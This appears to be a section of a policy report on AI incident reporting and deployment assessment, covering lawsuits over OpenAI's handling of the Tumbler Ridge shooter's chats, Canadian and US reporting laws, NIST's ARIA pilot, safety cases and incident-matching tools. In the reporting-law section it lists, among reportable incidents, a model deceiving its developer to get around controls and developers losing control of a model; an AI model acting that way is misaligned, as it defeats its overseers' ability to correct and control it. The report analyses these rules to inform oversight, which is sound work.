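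Reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because of a change that lets companies bundle related reports. NCMEC judged that only about half of the companies' reports in 2022 contained enough information for the police to act on. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024) found that officers were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. By one estimate, 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest.

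Each report of planned violence would be harder to judge than a report of an abuse image, because a violent sentence may be a plan, a story or a joke. An abuse image is usually illegal in itself, and software can match a known image against a list of digital fingerprints. But there would be far fewer reports of planned violence if companies reviewed them first. The invented example has thousands a year, compared with the CyberTipline's millions.

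The American law also shows how a duty to report can distort what companies do. It applies only once a company knows about the material and doesn't require anyone to search for it, partly because US courts might treat a compelled search as a government search that needs a warrant. A similar rule for threats would give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they couldn't be punished for failing to report what they never read. Companies that do review conversations would have a reason to report anything doubtful and let the police assess it.

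Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring large chatbot companies to have a review process and by sending reports through a clearing house with trained assessors. The police would also need to tell companies which reports were useful. Without that feedback, a company can't know whether its threshold is too strict or too loose until something terrible happens.

### The duty to warn in court

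McIntyre had counted 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman over the shooting by 8 December 2026. British Columbia filed its own on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. It chose California because that is where OpenAI decided not to call the police. OpenAI has argued that the victims' cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools.

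That list is also relevant to whether a call would have helped. A report in June 2025 would have given the authorities eight months before the attack, but the outcome would have depended on what they found and what the law let them do about it. Nobody can establish that a call would have prevented the attack, but the critics' argument depends only on the call creating a chance to prevent it.

OpenAI also denies that it had a legal duty to call the police. Bot Mutiny, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the company told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's courts created that duty in the 1970s. The comparison favours OpenAI in some respects, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer sees only text from a stranger. Mass attackers may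 also threaten a place or a crowd instead of a particular person, and the therapist's duty fits such threats badly. But OpenAI had set up a process for deciding whether to call the police and had put this account through it.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had considered a referral to the police.

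Much of the evidence is becoming public only because of the litigation. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the attacker's conversations and allowed only narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law among its reasons, but the judge noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest.

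After press reports linked ChatGPT to the killings, the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its systems' interactions with the attacker. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

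### Proposals to change Canadian law

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Companies that run chatbots would have a duty to act responsibly and would need crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on the details.

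The referral threshold is one of those details. OpenAI already had a protocol of a kind in June 2025, so a law that only required companies to have one would have changed nothing. Parliament or the new commission could instead set a minimum standard for when a company must refer a case, and check a sample of the cases it decided not to refer. That check would let outsiders see those decisions, which they could not do through a transparency report listing referrals or a duty to tell regulators about AI failures.

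British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had sought, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. The threat of prosecution would get executives' attention, but if it covered only failures to report, it would also push companies towards the first row of the table, where the police receive about 1,100 false reports for every real threat.

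<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher's pages held nothing on the CyberTipline. The legal duty, the NCMEC and OpenAI report counts, the share of actionable reports and the Stanford findings come from general knowledge, as does the 1970s origin of the therapist's duty to warn. Please check them before publication and add 2025 CyberTipline figures if they are available. -->

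## Methods for assessing deployments and reporting incidents

An assessor can examine a deployment by trying its procedures on sample cases, and could have done this with OpenAI's rule for calling the police. Researchers and safety engineers have proposed several other methods, but most have been tested only in small trials or not at all. Governments have also begun to require reports of serious incidents, which could reveal what an earlier assessment missed.

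### Context specification

An organisation that buys an AI system often has to rely on tests designed for developers. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest that the buyer should first decide what it needs to find out. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Collect the inputs: the system's purpose, the workflow it will join, the people who will use it, the people its output will affect, and records such as policies and incident logs.
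2. Ask those people what matters to them, in interviews, workshops or surveys. Documents describe the official procedure, but usually only staff can describe the shortcuts and the time pressure.
3. Turn each concern into something an evaluator can measure. For example, a worry that employees are losing critical skills becomes a question about over-reliance.
4. Work out how the system could cause each outcome, and what evidence would show it.

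The output is a "context brief" that lists the decisions to be made, the suspected causes of trouble and the missing evidence. It also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work.

The worked example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees, which wants to use AI to hire the controllers who run its trains. A tool bought from an outside supplier ranks the applicants, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about them. According to the brief, recruiters are short of time and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The brief also describes two suspected problems: reading the chatbot's summary first could influence how a recruiter views the application, and the tool may not select for skill at managing disruption. Nobody yet knows how often recruiters overrule the ranking, or whether anyone records those decisions.

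These questions are much more specific than those in the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers who will oversee a system but not how often they disagree with it. However, the rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work. They expect many organisations to lack the necessary skills and up-to-date documents. A brief also has no pass mark, so a manager who wants the tool can commission a brief and buy the tool regardless of the findings.

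### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tested AI applications through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which examines each application in three ways. In model testing, the application responds to a fixed set of prompts; in red teaming, people try to make it break its rules; and in field testing, people give it ordinary requests. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

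The pilot used three harmless tasks as substitutes for serious risks. An application that discussed a television series without spoiling the plot stood in for one that must protect private information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalised advice, including bias, and a travel planner represented the risk of confident falsehoods. NIST (2025) also counted it as a violation if an application withheld something it should have provided, such as a suitable recipe.

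Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10. It published examples for three applications:

| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Avoiding television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Of the three methods, field testing gave the television application its highest risk score and the meal planner its lowest. The methods draw on partly different questions, however, and NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other. One possible reason for the meal planner's low score is that NIST's fixed prompts mentioned nut allergies, coeliac disease and raw meat, which many ordinary users would never bring up. Observing real users therefore doesn't replace a well-designed model test.

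The labelling was also difficult. Annotators recorded a violation in 185 of 964 judgements about risk, recorded none in 445, and reached no verdict in the other 334. They would probably find it even harder to agree on whether a welfare decision was fair.

ARIA's field tests only partly resemble a real deployment. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", and the instructions asked participants to imagine they wanted to plan a trip. Participants had no backlog, no manager and no way to appeal. The method can show how people talk to an application, but not whether an organisation corrects its mistakes. NIST does not certify the applications it tests. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, agencies and industries will be able to adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance in later rounds.

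### Safety cases

McDermid and colleagues propose combining evidence about a model and its setting in structured arguments called safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire. Other industries followed after their own disasters, most recently high-rise residential construction after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to show how it will meet it.

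The author of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each can rest on evidence. The careful council from the parking permit example might claim that errors will cost no more than 100 of its 10,000 qualified applicants their permits. It would need to support three smaller claims:

- The model wrongly refuses no more than 5% of qualified applicants. The evidence is a test on the council's own past applications.
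- Reviewers catch at least 70% of wrong refusals at their normal workload. To check this, the council mixes files with known errors into the reviewers' work.
- Appeals correct at least half of the remaining errors. The evidence is a follow-up of a sample of refused applicants, including those who never appealed.

With these figures, 75 people would be left without a permit, so the main claim holds. If the council later doubled the reviewers' workload and the reviewers caught only 40% of the errors, 150 people would be left without one. The safety case would then fail even though the model hadn't changed, and the council would know which claim had failed.

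Habli and colleagues propose a safety case for AI with four connected parts, which cover ethical trade-offs, the wider system with its human oversight, any model built for one purpose, and any general-purpose model. They point out that recent work on safety cases for the most advanced models deals almost entirely with dangerous capabilities, considered apart from any particular deployment. OpenAI's proposal for documenting its training runs has a similar focus. Habli and colleagues would make arguments about dangerous capabilities one part of the larger case.

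Safety cases have a longer record than any other method here, but Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing them, acknowledge that critics find no robust evidence that the method works as a form of regulation. Industries adopted safety cases mainly because they seemed sensible. A review after the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. As with any self-assessment, someone independent also has to look for evidence that was left out.

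### Outside review of two real systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for outside reviewers and tried it on two real systems. The reviewer interviews people ranging from senior managers to those the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The reviewer then grades each stage of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", based on both how the team worked and what it achieved, and recommends improvements in a final report.

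Both trials found problems that a model test would have missed. One examined a private firm's tool for tagging business documents. Interviews with four employees suggested that the project began because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. The intended users had little say, and the designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The other trial examined a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Its seven participants included an official who wanted to know how the model affected applicants but had no way to find out.

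Kim and colleagues' trials were small, and they did not examine either system's data, measure performance or interview anyone who needed housing. The document tool was already out of use, so nobody could test whether their advice would have improved it. They also interviewed six experts. One, a lawyer at a car company, couldn't imagine any employer they had worked for volunteering for such a review. If that reluctance is typical, few of the organisations that most need a review will ask for one.

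### Matching a new product to past incidents

A team with no budget for outside reviewers can at least look up what went wrong with similar products. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool for this from 2,034 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database, and 10,443 AI products. The user describes a planned product, and a language model, GPT-4o, classifies it by eight features, such as its technology, field of use and type of user. RiskLens then scores every past incident:

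relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't. The s measures how similar the two descriptions are, the β values are weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with scenarios of how something similar could happen to the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

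For a digital wallet, RiskLens found a case in which users of a chatbot service could read each other's private conversations. A simpler search, based only on similar wording, returned a dispute about an image generator's training data.

In 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o judged the RiskLens suggestion more relevant 86.2% of the time. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings from which RiskLens learned, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. However, the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. Twenty-one people with experience of AI rated their own risk assessments more highly after using the tool. There was no control group, so an hour or two of thinking about risk might have had the same effect.

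The participants also said what was missing, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the team added 13 features in response. Whether the product and the incident had similar safeguards ranked only 14th in weight among the 21 features, but the weights were trained to predict relevance ratings and don't measure what causes harm. Tang and colleagues note that a record of a safeguard doesn't show whether it would stop a particular failure.

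Incomplete incident records limit any tool of this kind. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 incidents from the same database and found that developers and the organisations using AI rarely disclosed them. Many incidents resulted from poor decisions inside organisations, which are hard for outsiders to describe. Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps.

### Three reporting laws compared

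The EU, California and New York all require some AI developers to report incidents, but their laws cover very different events.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
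| What they must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
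| Start | December 2027 at the earliest, in practice | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The incident-reporting duty in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules, so the duty will probably have little effect until those rules apply. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists as between 2 and 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

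EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) reports industry complaints that many of these terms are vague. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of a malfunction include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy.

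The American definition is much narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose definitions closely follow California's, a critical safety incident is one of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
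- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was a late compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days, as in California, and that legislators got this shortened. The 72 hours start once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, while in California developers have to report only incidents that have definitely happened. A developer in New York can't delay its report by continuing to investigate, but it can correct the report later.

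New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final Act left out protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's law includes it. This omission is serious because an employee who knows about an unreported incident may be the only person able to tell the authorities.

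### Harms that fall outside the reporting laws

None of the main cases so far would clearly have required a report in California or New York. Sepsis software and face recognition are not built on models of the required size. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people, far fewer than 50, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI lost control of ChatGPT. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so it would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

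The gap is partly deliberate. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that the RAISE Act concerns catastrophe, while most other state AI laws concern matters such as bias and discrimination. But laws against discrimination don't necessarily require anyone to report discriminatory systems.

The EU's duty reaches further into ordinary deployments. A recruitment tool that illegally rejected older applicants could count as a serious incident, because it would breach laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty still leaves out several kinds of harm:

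- Harm from systems below the high-risk tier, such as general chatbots and the tool that only organises CVs.
- Mistakes that are costly but neither serious nor illegal. A wrongly refused parking permit would probably not qualify.
- Near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody is hurt.

It is unclear whether human failures count as reportable incidents. A developer would clearly have something to report if a fault stopped its sepsis software from sending an alert and the patient died, but if a nurse dismissed a correct alert, the developer could argue that its system had worked. Yet many of the failures at Penda's clinics were of this second kind.

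Small harms can also add up without any one of them reaching a threshold. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's incident tracker, says that the erosion of rights and privacy is less obvious in a single incident but adds up to significant harm. If a council wrongly refused hundreds of permits, a duty to publish how many appeals succeed each year would reveal more than an incident law would.

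### What nine other industries do

Other industries have decades of experience with reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

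- whether the purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether reports cover safety, rights or security
- whether they cover hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or hidden from everyone
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the lessons, publishing the report or investigating the company

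The purpose of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet, so a system meant for learning needs to protect the people who report, while one meant for accountability has to be able to punish them. Few systems manage both, and Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate ones.

US aviation has the best-known system for learning from incident reports. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Confidentiality was evidently not enough without the industry's support. Wei and Heim doubt that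 AI companies would be as willing as airlines to take part, because they compete fiercely, share little about their models and have almost no unions to help run such a system.

Compulsory reporting works best for severe, clearly defined harms. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under these laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies could similarly use vague terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident to avoid reporting.

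For AI, Wei and Heim suggest combining the two approaches. For the most severe incidents, a developer might have to send a short report quickly and add the details later, as New York now allows. Voluntary channels would collect near misses from employees, users and outside researchers, and would not punish people for reporting their own. Companies would also need a good way for customers to complain to them directly. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Wei and Heim did not work out whether the benefits of these measures would exceed the costs.

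### The cost for small organisations

A dental practice with six employees can't spend weeks on a context brief. Even the small trials by Kim and colleagues took an hour or two of each participant's time, not counting the reviewers' analysis. Large organisations could spare the time, but small ones might copy a template or give up on a useful product.

Much of the work doesn't have to be repeated, though. The developer of a booking assistant could give every dentist most of a safety case, and each dentist would add only who checks the bookings, how patients can complain and who can switch the assistant off. Kim and colleagues suggest concentrating reviews on high-risk uses and starting early, when problems are cheaper to fix. The three reporting laws also place most of the work on developers. Exempting small deployers completely would be a mistake, because they are the least likely to have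 a second reviewer, but a short form that somebody checks would probably do more good than a long, unchecked one.

### Confidential reports

Companies have fair reasons not to publish incident reports. A description of a security flaw may help an attacker, and an honest account of a mistake may help the other side in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. They also warn that firms afraid of litigation may write less down.

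The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which favours the companies. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. This summary could show that incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital couldn't learn from it that a particular setting had failed elsewhere.

Incident reports can describe what happened without identifying who was involved, as they do in aviation. Anonymity is easier to preserve among thousands of flights a day than among the handful of companies training the largest models, where almost any detail could identify the company. The method should work much better for ordinary deployments, since an account of recruiters who stopped reading applications an AI system ranked low could come from any of thousands of employers.

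### Reports that nobody reads

Incident reports are useful only if someone has time to act on them, and the police officers who receive CyberTipline reports are overwhelmed. New York's office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so reports from people harmed by a deployment can go unread. Scattered rules make matters worse. Wei and Heim count at least 45 sometimes overlapping federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, run by 22 US agencies.

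A single entry point for reports can help. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency responsible. California and New York are unlikely to receive more reports than they can read, because their definitions are narrow. A wider reporting duty that covered ordinary deployments would need a budget for analysts, who would have to tell the people filing reports what they had learned.

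### Learning only after harm

An incident report arrives too late to help the person already hurt. The best answer to this objection is to report near misses as well, because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so an organisation that counted only major harm would ignore most of its evidence.

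Penda's count of unresolved red warnings provided similar evidence, and a regulator could request such figures without waiting for a death.

Near misses are less reassuring when the first failure could be a catastrophe, as with a model that could help someone start a pandemic. For that kind of risk, incident reports can only supplement pre-release tests of what the model can do.
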